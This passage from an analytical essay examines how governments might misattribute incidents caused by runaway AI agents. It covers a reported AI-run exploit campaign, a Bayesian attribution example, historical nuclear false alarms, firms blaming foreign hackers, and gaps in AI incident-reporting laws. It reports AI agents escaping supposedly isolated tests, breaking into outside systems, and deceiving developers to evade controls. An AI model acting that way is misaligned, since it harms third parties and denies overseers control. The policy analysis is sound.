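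If officials can't tell whether an AI agent was involved in an accident or attack, they have little reason to ask an AI laboratory for its logs. They also have no count of past AI incidents to help them judge how likely another one is.

### A deliberate attack by an AI system

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes an attack that nobody could mistake for an accident. The group's analysts believe it was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish, and they called the system exploit_agent. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) explains that the system compared widely used software before and after a security fix, inferred the flaw, wrote a program to exploit it and launched the attack automatically. The targets were computers whose owners had not yet installed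 the fix.

According to Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, Google found the system on an exposed server that also held data stolen from victims. The operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked.

The server's contents make the intent clear. They included tools for guessing passwords and installing hidden access points on victims' websites, and a script that deleted rival hackers' access points. An agent that has strayed from a test has no obvious reason to delete those. A configuration file also contained instructions on where to enter the access keys for "auto-exploitation", so someone was running the system for that purpose.

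Investigators at a French university would probably have seen much less. They would have had records of a fast, noisy intrusion, but an agent that had escaped from a test could have left similar records. The noise would make a careful spy less likely, but investigators could not use it to tell whether the agent came from a criminal or a laboratory.

There was less evidence about who the operators were. Google's attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code, and its researchers named neither a group nor a state. That was sensible, because people speak Russian in many countries, anyone can plant a comment, and a language model can write one in any language its user chooses. But if France had been in a confrontation with Moscow that week, a minister could easily have called the operators "Russian" instead of "Russian-speaking".

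### The explanation missing from the list

The payment case shows how much an analyst's conclusion can depend on which explanations they consider. The numbers are invented. Before examining the evidence, the analyst gives a 60 per cent probability to the hostile state, 30 per cent to criminals and 10 per cent to a runaway AI agent. The evidence is a fast intrusion with stolen passwords, activity around the clock, little attempt to hide and no demand for money.

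The analyst estimates how likely that evidence would be under each explanation: 0.5 for the state, which would often hide better, 0.05 for criminals, who would normally want to be paid, and 0.8 for a runaway agent. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the evidence under that explanation, then divides each result by the sum of all three, which here is 0.395.

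| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of the evidence | Product | Result | Result if the analyst never lists the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | 60% | 0.5 | 0.300 | 76% | 95% |
| Criminals | 30% | 0.05 | 0.015 | 4% | 5% |
| Runaway agent | 10% | 0.8 | 0.080 | 20% | not considered |

With all three explanations included, the probability that the state is responsible is about 76 per cent. If the analyst never thinks of a runaway agent, the total falls to 0.315 and the state's probability rises to about 95 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the 95 per cent assumes that either the state or criminals did it, and the minister will take it as the overall probability that the state did.

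More evidence can make this worse. Suppose a second, independent set of clues arrives, as likely under each explanation as the first set was. For the analyst with the full list, the probability that the state did it falls to 70 per cent and the probability that a runaway agent did it rises to 30. The analyst with the short list becomes 99.5 per cent sure that the state did it. The clues fit a runaway agent best, but the short list omits that explanation, so the state is the best remaining match. Nothing in the calculation reveals the omission, because the evidence fits the state reasonably well.

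Adding "something else" to the list of explanations would help only a little, since it is hard to say how likely the evidence would be under an explanation nobody has described. It is better to list the runaway agent by name and look for evidence that would distinguish it from a state, starting with the laboratories' logs. If a search of the logs would miss a laboratory's own agent half the time, finding nothing would lower the agent's probability from 20 to 11 per cent and raise the state's to 85 per cent. Investigators would then have better grounds for suspecting the state than if they had never considered an agent.

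The starting probabilities are also doubtful. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, argues that states are likely to be behind attacks in a narrower range of conditions than people usually think. If the analyst started with 30 per cent for the state and 60 for criminals, the same evidence would leave the state at 58 per cent. The 10 per cent for a runaway agent is even harder to defend, because nobody has a full count of such accidents. Even if the 76 per cent were correct, the government would still have to weigh the harm each possible mistake would do before deciding whether to respond.

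### Stuxnet and the opposite omission

Engineers can make the opposite error and mistake an attack for an accident if they consider only technical faults. Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, put stress on the parts of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Rid and Buchanan write that the machines broke down over months, if not years. Researchers discovered the main version of Stuxnet in July 2010 and later traced the earliest versions to November 2005.

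Centrifuges also break down without sabotage. Until the sabotage at Natanz was discovered, engineers there presumably blamed at least some of the failures on bad parts or poor assembly. If they had not considered sabotage, each new failure would have made one of the ordinary explanations look more convincing. Mistaking sabotage for an ordinary fault postpones a confrontation, but it also lets the attacker continue.

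Once the code was public, several companies and research institutes examined different parts of it, and their combined work narrowed the list of suspects. Stuxnet used four or five software flaws that the vendors did not know about, an unprecedented number. Its developers also had detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz and must have tested the attack on centrifuges of the same type. Rid and Buchanan conclude that probably no private group, and few governments, could have built it. Richard Clarke, a former American counter-terrorism official, thought the program's careful checks on its target had the feel of "a team of Washington lawyers".

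The unknown flaws would be a weaker clue today. Otto reports that Google counted 22 such flaws exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. An AI agent might find several unknown flaws, but its operator would still need to obtain the right centrifuges to test the attack.

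## What happened in earlier false alarms and wrong accusations?

Governments have mistaken technical faults, teenage hackers and a research rocket for enemy attacks. Officials usually corrected the mistake before anyone retaliated, often by checking an independent source. But a doubtful explanation of an explosion in 1898 and a false report of a sea battle in 1964 helped lead the United States into wars.

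### Four nuclear alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Forden recounts in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that American missile crews received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off. The president's emergency command plane also took off, but the president was not on board.

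According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), software simulating a Soviet attack was running as a test on NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live warning display. Newspapers had reported instead that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. Engineers could not reproduce the fault. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. The AI testing accidents of 2026 had a similar cause, since supposedly isolated tests turned out to be connected to the real world.

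Officers checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no missiles and cancelled the alert within minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that tensions were low, so some people doubted the warning from the start. Five days later, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". The two governments quarrelled even though the accident had harmed nobody and neither disputed its origin.

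A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next serious alarm seven months later, on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally 000, partly to confirm that the line was working. The chip replaced some zeros with twos. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023), a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines at 2:25 a.m., and 18 seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27 a duty officer sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

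NORAD reported a minute later that no sensor had detected anything. But the false numbers kept appearing, and at 2:49 officers called the kind of conference that brings in senior commanders. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific two minutes later. The conference ended at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading.

The officers could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack, and the numbers on their screens were inconsistent. Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for the delay and suspects that the operators' checklists had no option for distrusting the display. Three days later, while NORAD was running the same computers to reproduce the error, the false warnings returned and the bomber crews started their engines again. Two senators who investigated the alarms worried that an enemy might one day feed stray data into the system to cause similar confusion. The worry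 was reasonable, but an operator trained to share it would be slower to accept that a strange reading was only a fault.

One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. An aide phoned to report that more than 200 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no missiles. The National Security Archive dates the call to 1979. *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the think tank Chatham House (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), and Kimball (2019) both date it to 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely, because the calls came at about three in the morning and the 1979 alarm happened at a different time of day.

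The Soviet Union had its own false alarm just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. The sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds looked like rocket flames. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had perhaps eight to ten minutes before it would be too late to retaliate. He reported a false alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, could not see their trails, and did not trust the new system. Lewis and colleagues write that it took another 15 to 20 minutes to become clear that he was right.

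Petrov made that judgement at a tense time, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*). His reasoning also depended on the number of launches falsely reported. Forden thinks that if the glare had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles. That may overstate the danger, since officers at several higher levels would also have had to believe the alarm, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

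On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a missile from an American submarine that could explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia a month earlier, but the message apparently never reached them. The crews had a few minutes to judge the rocket's path, which led away from Russia. Russian satellites watching the American missile fields would also have shown no wider attack.

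President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some Western writers consider the alarm the most dangerous moment of the nuclear age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) gives reasons to doubt this. Podvig told the site that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin on the day it happened, and he found it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. Russia's army was doing badly in Chechnya at the time, and a Moscow newspaper suggested that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. If these accounts are right, the alarm added little to the risk of war, and the government used it to look strong.

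### Suspected hackers

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders got into unclassified American military computers. Some of the traffic had passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise and within the month had traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California, who had help from a young Israeli. Iraq had a motive and the timing would have suited it, but it was not involved.

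In November 2011 an Illinois state intelligence centre reported that someone in Russia had hacked a water district's control system and destroyed a pump. Analysts had correctly identified a Russian internet address in the logs beside a contractor's username, but they wrongly assumed that a hacker had stolen the password. The contractor had logged in during a family holiday in Russia that June, five months before the pump failed, because the water district had asked for help. Federal investigators cleared up the matter in about two weeks, but a phone call to the contractor could have done so before the report went out.

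In December 2016, Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, checked its computers for signs of Russian hacking that the federal government had just published, and found a suspicious connection on one laptop. On 30 December, a day after the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats over election interference, the Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid through the utility. The laptop was not connected to the grid, and the newspaper corrected the story. Vermont's governor had already publicly condemned Vladimir Putin when the newspaper reported, a few days later, that investigators had found no sign that Russia had targeted the utility.

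When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, people suspected a cyberattack within hours. The Spanish government at first ruled nothing out, and a judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. Spain's grid operator said the next day that it had found no sign of an intrusion. In November 2026, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez attributed the blackout to an overvoltage, meaning the grid's voltage rose too high (Europa Press, *Sánchez atribuye el apagón a una sobretensión*, 2026).

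Spaniards still disagree about who was at fault for the 2025 blackout. The energy company Repsol is suing Spanish power firms for €120 million (Euronews, *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout*, 2026), while Fresco rejects the widespread claim that renewable energy caused the failure (*Un año después del apagón, sí sabemos sus causas*, 2026). These bitter disputes are taking place in Spanish courts and newspapers, but they might have become a dispute with another country if the government had named a foreign culprit on the first evening and then had to defend the accusation.

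### When a doubtful reading fed a war

The American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour on 15 February 1898, killing more than 250 of its crew. Spain still ruled Cuba and was fighting a rebellion there that many Americans supported. A US Navy inquiry concluded in March that a mine had set off the ship's ammunition. It did not identify who had laid the mine, but much of the American press blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. In 1976 a study led by an American admiral, Hyman Rickover, found that a coal fire inside the ship was the more likely cause. Specialists still disagree about the cause, so the accusation against Spain is doubtful but not proven wrong.

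The second Gulf of Tonkin report was a clearer error. North Vietnamese boats had attacked an American destroyer on 2 August 1964. Two nights later the same ship and another destroyer reported a second attack, based largely on radar and sonar readings in bad weather. Within hours the commander on the scene warned that many of the reports looked doubtful and advised a full review before further action. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that night anyway. On 7 August Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia, and that authorisation became the main legal basis for the American war in Vietnam. A historian at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, later concluded that the second attack never happened.

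Johnson's government had time to check, and the best-placed officer had asked it to. But the first attack made a second one easy to believe, and some officials already wanted a reason to act. So did Americans who favoured war with Spain in 1898. Szarejko and Arquilla recount an older example from Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, who argued that a false warning of a French invasion sparked the Seven Years' War in the eighteenth century. In 1898 and 1964, at least, the mistake made an existing conflict worse, so neither case shows that a single wrong accusation can start a war between countries that were getting along.

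### What an AI incident would lack

The table compares the cases by how officials or later investigators corrected each mistake.

| Case | Suspected | Actual or likely cause | Time to correct | What corrected it | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Soviet missiles | Test data on live screens | Minutes | Satellites and radars | Low |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | Soviet missiles | Faulty chip | 32 minutes | Satellites and radars | High |
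| Petrov, 1983 | American missiles | Sunlight on clouds | About 15–20 minutes after his report | Doubt about motive; no missiles arrived | High |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | American missile | Research rocket | Minutes | The rocket's path | Low |
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Teenagers | Weeks | Tracing the intruders | High |
| Illinois pump, 2011 | Russian hackers | Ordinary pump failure | About two weeks | Talking to the contractor | Low |
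| Burlington, 2016 | Russian hackers | Harmless connection | Days | Checking the laptop | High |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Cyberattack | Overvoltage | First findings in a day | Grid data | Moderate |
| Maine, 1898 | Spanish mine | Probably a coal fire | 78 years, still disputed | Engineering study | High |
| Tonkin, 1964 | Second attack | Misread signals | Doubts in hours, proof in decades | Intelligence records | High |

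The nuclear alarms warned of missiles that did not exist. An officer who did nothing would know within half an hour that the alarm was false, because nothing would have exploded. An AI accident does real damage, as the explosion on the Maine did. In the payment case, the pensions are still missing on the fifth day, so waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to find the cause.

NORAD's officers knew which satellites and radars to check, but a finance ministry whose systems fail has no comparable instrument for detecting a runaway agent. The nearest equivalent is an AI company's logs, which the ministry may not know to ask for. In the Illinois case, by contrast, the records that led analysts to suspect Russia already contained the contractor's name.

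Doubt about motive would also help investigators less. Petrov could reason that five missiles were far too few for an attack. An investigator can't dismiss a cyber intrusion for being small, because states carry out small intrusions all the time. Odd behaviour by an AI agent, such as breaking into a pension system and taking nothing, might look like preparation for something worse.

The one advantage an AI incident usually has over a missile warning is that the government has more time to decide how to respond. It can wait a week before retaliating for a cyber intrusion without risking the loss of its nuclear forces in the meantime. However, several of the 2026 incidents took months to explain. Johnson also ordered his air strikes within hours, even though waiting would have done little military harm. Szarejko and Arquilla also suspect that officials responding to a cyber operation with conventional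 force may be less cautious than officers deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

Whether an accident happens at a time of low tension is a matter of luck, but low tension isn't strictly necessary for reaching the right answer. Petrov and the Solar Sunrise investigators both reached it at tense moments, and in the Chinese ship episode of 2026, officials checked the intelligence in time despite the war with Iran. In 1898 and 1964, however, the tension gave people a reason to stop looking for another explanation.

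It also matters whether the first response can be reversed. On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command had its bomber crews start their engines because of bad information, then had them shut the engines off. Because the bombers were still on the ground, the next half-hour of confusion was much less dangerous than if they had been flying toward the Soviet Union.

### Luck or working safeguards?

After the alarms of June 1980, defence secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts, but was confident that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible step. But Sagan argued, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that the same alarm could have gone worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with it or if relations had been more hostile. He also thought that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals to avoid admitting that the warning system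 was badly designed. The chip failure behind the June alarms came only seven months after the Pentagon had promised to prevent a repeat of the 1979 alarm.

Lewis and colleagues conclude from 13 cases that the world has been lucky. They argue that individuals, often disobeying orders or protocol, prevented disaster several times. That description fits Petrov better than it fits the Americans in 1980, who mostly followed their checklists and were slow to trust what the satellites showed. It is also hard to tell how much good judgement depended on luck. Petrov was covering a colleague's shift that night. A less sceptical officer might have confirmed the alarm, though that officer's superiors might then have rejected it.

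Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concludes that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have almost always been careful and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war. The 1995 rocket incident supports his view, since it looks less dangerous once one considers how Russian procedures worked. He is also right that a false alarm is not a failure of the whole system if the system includes people who check the alarm.

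People who disagree about how close the world has come to nuclear war often rely on the same incidents. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) compiles 60 historical incidents but does not estimate how close each came, because experts disagree. Its discussion of the Cuban missile crisis includes conflicting accounts of a Soviet submarine. In some, the commander ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo and another officer refused to allow its launch. In others, the submarine was never close to firing.

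The historical record can't settle the dispute, partly because of survivorship bias. Every nuclear false alarm available for study ended without a nuclear war, and that outcome can't show whether the chance of war was one in ten or one in a million. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, argues that this bias runs through research on nuclear weapons. The bias also limits the conclusions of *Too Close for Comfort*, which Pelopidas co-wrote.

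A run of incidents that didn't lead to nuclear war can prove little about how dangerous each one was. Suppose, hypothetically, that someone thinks it equally likely that every incident has a 5 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war or that every incident has a 0.1 per cent chance. The chance of getting through 12 independent incidents without a war would be 54 per cent at the higher risk and 99 per cent at the lower. Twelve incidents without a war should therefore raise that person's confidence in the lower risk only from 50 to 65 per cent.

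Counting all 49 of Tertrais's cases would raise it to 92 per cent. But that assumes each case really tested the safeguards, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. If some were never dangerous, their peaceful endings are no evidence that the safeguards work. And if a large enough nuclear war would have left no historians, anyone doing the calculation would see a record with no such war, whichever estimate of the risk was correct. This objection is weaker for a limited war, which would leave plenty of people to record it.

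The known cases of wrong accusation are also a biased sample, but for a different reason: historians may never learn that a sanction or a secret act of retaliation was a mistake. Rickover could reopen the Maine case because the Navy had photographed and described the wreck in 1911. A stray AI agent may leave no comparable evidence if its developer deletes the logs before anyone asks for them.

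## Why might firms and officials blame foreign hackers for their own failures?

When their own systems fail, firms and officials sometimes benefit from blaming a foreign attacker, because that is more comfortable than admitting to bad software or ignored warnings. They are also often the first to tell the government what happened. In most of the earlier false alarms, the people who misread the evidence had nothing to gain from the mistake.

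### What a foreign culprit is worth

A company that loses its customers' data has to answer for its security, and it looks negligent if teenagers got in with an old trick. Blaming a foreign intelligence service lets it argue that no private firm could have kept such an intruder out. That argument attracts sympathy, weakens lawsuits from customers and shareholders, and makes it easier to ask the government for help. When Yahoo blamed a state in 2016 for a huge breach, Reuters reported that people generally see state hackers as more capable than criminals (Carrier Management, 2016). That perception could help Yahoo limit the damage and complete its sale to Verizon, a telecoms company.

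Officials can gain as much as firms from blaming foreign hackers. A minister whose payment system breaks down has to explain who bought it and who ignored the warnings. If a hostile state attacked it, the minister can blame that state instead and ask for a larger budget and wider powers. In the payment case, suppose that auditors had told the finance ministry a year earlier to tighten its password rules. The minister would then have a personal reason to blame the rival state, and might also help decide how to respond.

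### An attack that never happened

In May 2017 the comedian John Oliver urged viewers to write to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, in support of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The agency's online comment system broke down. David Bray, the FCC's chief information officer, publicly blamed "deliberate attempts by external actors". An FCC official was 99.9 per cent confident that outsiders were responsible, according to Next TV's *FCC Report Finds HBO's Oliver-Incented Deluge Crashed Agency's Electronic Comment System*. The chairman, Ajit Pai, repeated the claim in a letter to two senators.

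More than a year later, the agency's inspector general found that the likely cause was a surge of genuine visitors to a badly designed system. Investigators could not entirely rule out attempts to disrupt it, but thought any were far too small to matter. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack* quotes their conclusion that the published account was, at best, "a rush to judgment". Pai said that Bray had given him inaccurate information.

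The story helped the agency by drawing attention away from managers who had known that Oliver might cover net neutrality but had not warned the technical staff. It was also, according to Senator Ron Wyden, convenient cover for ignoring millions of people who opposed Pai's plans. Congress's approval of money to redesign the comment system is weak evidence of anyone's motive, because a system that collapses under ordinary traffic needs redesigning anyway.

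FCC officials blamed an attacker for their own agency's failure. They never accused a foreign state, and in that dispute an anonymous attacker was enough to shift the blame.

### Yahoo's claim about Russia

In September 2016 Yahoo announced that a "state-sponsored actor" had stolen data from 500 million accounts, but it published no technical evidence. InfoArmor, a security company, examined a small sample of the stolen records and concluded that an Eastern European criminal gang was responsible. An American government source told Reuters that there was no hard evidence yet either way.

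Six months later, American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* alleges that the officers protected, directed and paid the hackers. They also allegedly used the stolen data to get into the accounts of Russian journalists and of American and Russian officials. The indictment was only an accusation, but it gave names, dates and methods, and supported a claim many specialists had doubted.

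InfoArmor was partly right, because the break-in was ordinary crime as well as espionage. One of the hackers allegedly used the same access to search users' emails for gift card numbers and to steal contacts from at least 30 million accounts for a spam campaign.

A true accusation can still distract people from a company's failings. *Why the U.S. Gave Russia Too Much Credit for the Yahoo Hacks* (Roberts, 2017) relays a former prosecutor's complaint that the espionage story helped Yahoo avoid answering for sloppy security. Later findings by the American markets regulator make the complaint more credible. According to the SEC (2018), Yahoo's security team knew within days of the December 2014 intrusion that Russian hackers had taken the data, and senior managers and lawyers received reports about it. These findings support what Yahoo said about the culprit but contradict its 2016 statement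 that it had discovered the intrusion only recently. The company, by then called Altaba, agreed to pay $35 million without admitting or denying the findings.

Investigators should give a self-serving claim little weight, but they shouldn't treat it as evidence of the opposite. Suppose states are behind 30 per cent of large breaches, and companies blame a state in 90 per cent of those cases. If companies also blame a state for 30 per cent of the other breaches, the claim raises the probability that a state was responsible from 30 to 56 per cent, but if they do so for 80 per cent of them, it rises to only 33 per cent.

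### Lies and motivated reasoning

Someone who blames foreign hackers may be lying, either because they know the claim is false or because they have no idea whether it is true. Others believe the claim sincerely through motivated reasoning: they welcomed the conclusion, so they accepted weak evidence and stopped looking. Governments need to worry about both, and the remedies differ. Penalties may deter a liar, but an official who believes the claim doesn't expect to be proved wrong. Sincere officials are probably also more convincing when they brief ministers and allies.

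Comparing public statements with what people did and wrote in private is one way to tell the two apart. Yahoo's staff identified Russian hackers in 2014, long before the company had a sale to protect, which makes it more likely that Yahoo believed what it later announced. The hackers' nationality did not by itself show that they worked for the state. The FCC's private conduct does not fit its public story well. The agency never classified the breakdown internally as a security incident, did not refer it to the Department of Homeland Security, and prepared none of the documents its own procedures required. An adviser said he had argued extensively with Bray about the wording of the announcement.

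Even so, an official who felt certain and saw no need to check could have left the same record as one who was lying. The inspector general thought three officials might have broken the law by lying to Congress and referred the matter to the Justice Department, but prosecutors declined to bring charges. A friend of Bray's said the investigators never contacted him. The inquiry ended without establishing whether anyone had lied.

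It is even harder to know how often either thing happens, since two cases are too few to estimate a rate. The FCC case came to light because the agency has an inspector general who could question staff, and most companies have no equivalent.

### When blaming a state costs money

Insurance is probably the strongest reason for a company not to blame a state. Many policies contain a war exclusion, which lets the insurer refuse to pay for losses caused by war or a government's hostile acts. A company that blames a state may therefore give its insurer grounds to deny the claim.

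Merck, an American drug maker, lost about $1.4 billion in 2017 to NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments blamed on Russia. Its property insurers invoked an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". According to Simpson Thacher's *New Jersey Appellate Court Affirms That War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage* (2023), the insurers cited a consultant who thought people working for or on behalf of Russia had very likely orchestrated the attack.

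A New Jersey trial court sided with Merck, reading the war exclusion as covering traditional war between armed forces. It noted that the insurers could have rewritten the clause to mention cyberattacks but had not (National Law Review). An appeals court agreed in May 2023 that the clause required military action (Carrier Management, 2023). About $699 million was then still in dispute with eight insurers (Sams, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack*). The state's supreme court took the case, but the parties settled confidentially in January 2024 before it ruled (Insurance Journal, 2024, *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack*). Merck won in the lower courts because the attack was not the kind of act the exclusion covered, so it did not need to show that Russia was innocent.

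Insurers have since rewritten their clauses. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, required from March 2023 that policies sold specifically for cyber losses exclude state-backed attacks. However, *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) sorts the clauses into types, and only the broadest type excludes every state-backed attack. The table applies three of the permitted types to four hypothetical losses in peacetime. "Covered" means only that this clause does not exclude the loss.

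| Cause of the loss | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hackers damage one company | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| A state attack seriously impairs a country, and the loss occurs there | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| The same attack causes a loss in another country | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| A runaway AI agent, with no state involved | Covered | Covered | Covered |

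Suppose a company has an insured loss of $100 million and expects that blaming a state would save it $20 million in lawsuits. Under a Type 1 clause, the company should expect to lose money by blaming a state if doing so adds more than 20 percentage points to the chance that the insurer successfully refuses to pay. Under the other two types, a company that has suffered an ordinary break-in risks very little by naming a state. How much insurance discourages a company from blaming a state therefore depends on its policy, and many versions of the exclusion are in use, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*.

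The insurer has the opposite interest. If no government has attributed the attack to a state, the insurer must prove that one was behind it, as Mallesons' *Lloyd’s of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions* explains. The insurer has a reason to hire consultants to look for state involvement, and to welcome an official accusation. A government reading a private forensic report should find out who paid for it.

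A victim's interests can change if the intruder may have been a runaway AI agent. A company with a Type 1 clause would much rather learn that an American laboratory had lost control of an agent than that Russian officers had broken in, so it has a financial reason to ask for the laboratory's logs. A finance ministry that bears its own losses has no financial reason to ask for them.

### Disclosure duties and the cost of being caught

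Publicly traded companies must not mislead investors about a breach. This rule discourages lying, but it can also push a company towards naming a state. In October 2024 four technology companies agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between $990,000 and $4 million each over their accounts of the SolarWinds breach, in which intruders got in through widely used software. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024) explains that the SEC faulted one of them, Avaya, partly for omitting that the intruder was probably a state.

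Avaya's omission suggests that companies do not always want to blame a state. A technology company with government customers may find it more embarrassing to admit that foreign spies read its email than to report vague "suspicious activity". Yahoo's announcement was different because the theft was so large that the company needed to explain it. Two SEC commissioners voted against the 2024 penalties, arguing that disclosures should focus on a breach's impact and that reasonable investors would not have cared about many of the missing details.

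Examples of anyone being punished for blaming the wrong attacker are harder to find. Yahoo was penalized for failing to disclose its breach, nobody at the FCC faced charges, and international law doesn't forbid accusations based on weak evidence. Officials can lose their reputations, but the FCC's inspector general took more than a year to report. The prospect of such a late finding may not deter a minister who expects the crisis to be over in a week.

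### AI laboratories hold the evidence

After an AI accident, the laboratory usually has the best evidence about its own responsibility. It decides whether to search its logs and, unless a reporting rule applies, when to tell a government. It could claim that foreign hackers hijacked the agent or stole its access keys, and outsiders would struggle to check that claim.

No laboratory is known to have blamed foreign hackers for the accidents of 2026. OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in a day after contacting the victim, and the problem in its other cases was late disclosure. Delay is also safer for a laboratory than a false story about foreign hackers, which could later be exposed. But delay can have a similar effect, because a victim who hears nothing may suspect a foreign state anyway.

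American states have begun to require AI companies to report incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's law, SB 53, as leaving companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, while giving public bodies the means to check them. The statute, as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

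Most accidents that resemble hacking fall outside that definition. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Catastrophic harm also counts, but only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) find that only one trigger, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, applies without confirmed harm.

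California's government said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This is evidence against the idea that laboratories simply want to hide their accidents, although a company that has already admitted an accident has less to lose from stricter rules than one that hasn't.

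The payment case would probably fall below the Californian threshold too, unless somebody died or missing wages counted as property damage. Even if it qualified, the laboratory, which discovers its mistake on the fifth day, could lawfully wait until the twentieth to report it. If a laboratory never searches its logs, the reporting period may never begin. The report would go to an office in California, which may share it with the federal government. The federal government would still have to tell its ally. CalMatters (2025) noted that the public can't request the reports and that companies may ask to black out trade secrets. That secrecy makes it easier for a company to report honestly, but it also keeps the information from a foreign victim.

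The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Gomez and colleagues write that all four of its categories of "serious incident" require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. They point out that a developer often can't see harm that occurs outside its own systems. In the payment case, the laboratory doesn't know it has anything to report until someone connects its agent with the missing pensions. In August 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation called laboratories' disclosures voluntary and embryonic, which is still a fair description for accidents below the legal thresholds.

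Gomez and colleagues propose that a developer's loss of control should trigger an immediate alert, even if no one has confirmed harm. They borrow the idea from international health rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. In the payment case, the laboratory could then report a missing agent without knowing where it had gone, if its monitoring detected the loss. Its willingness to look would still depend on the consequences of reporting. Aviation authorities investigate near-misses under a no-blame principle, partly so that people will admit to them. A similar promise to AI laboratories would bring in more early reports, but if it also covered negligence, laboratories would have less reason to keep agents contained.

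## Could a third party provoke a war between two rivals?

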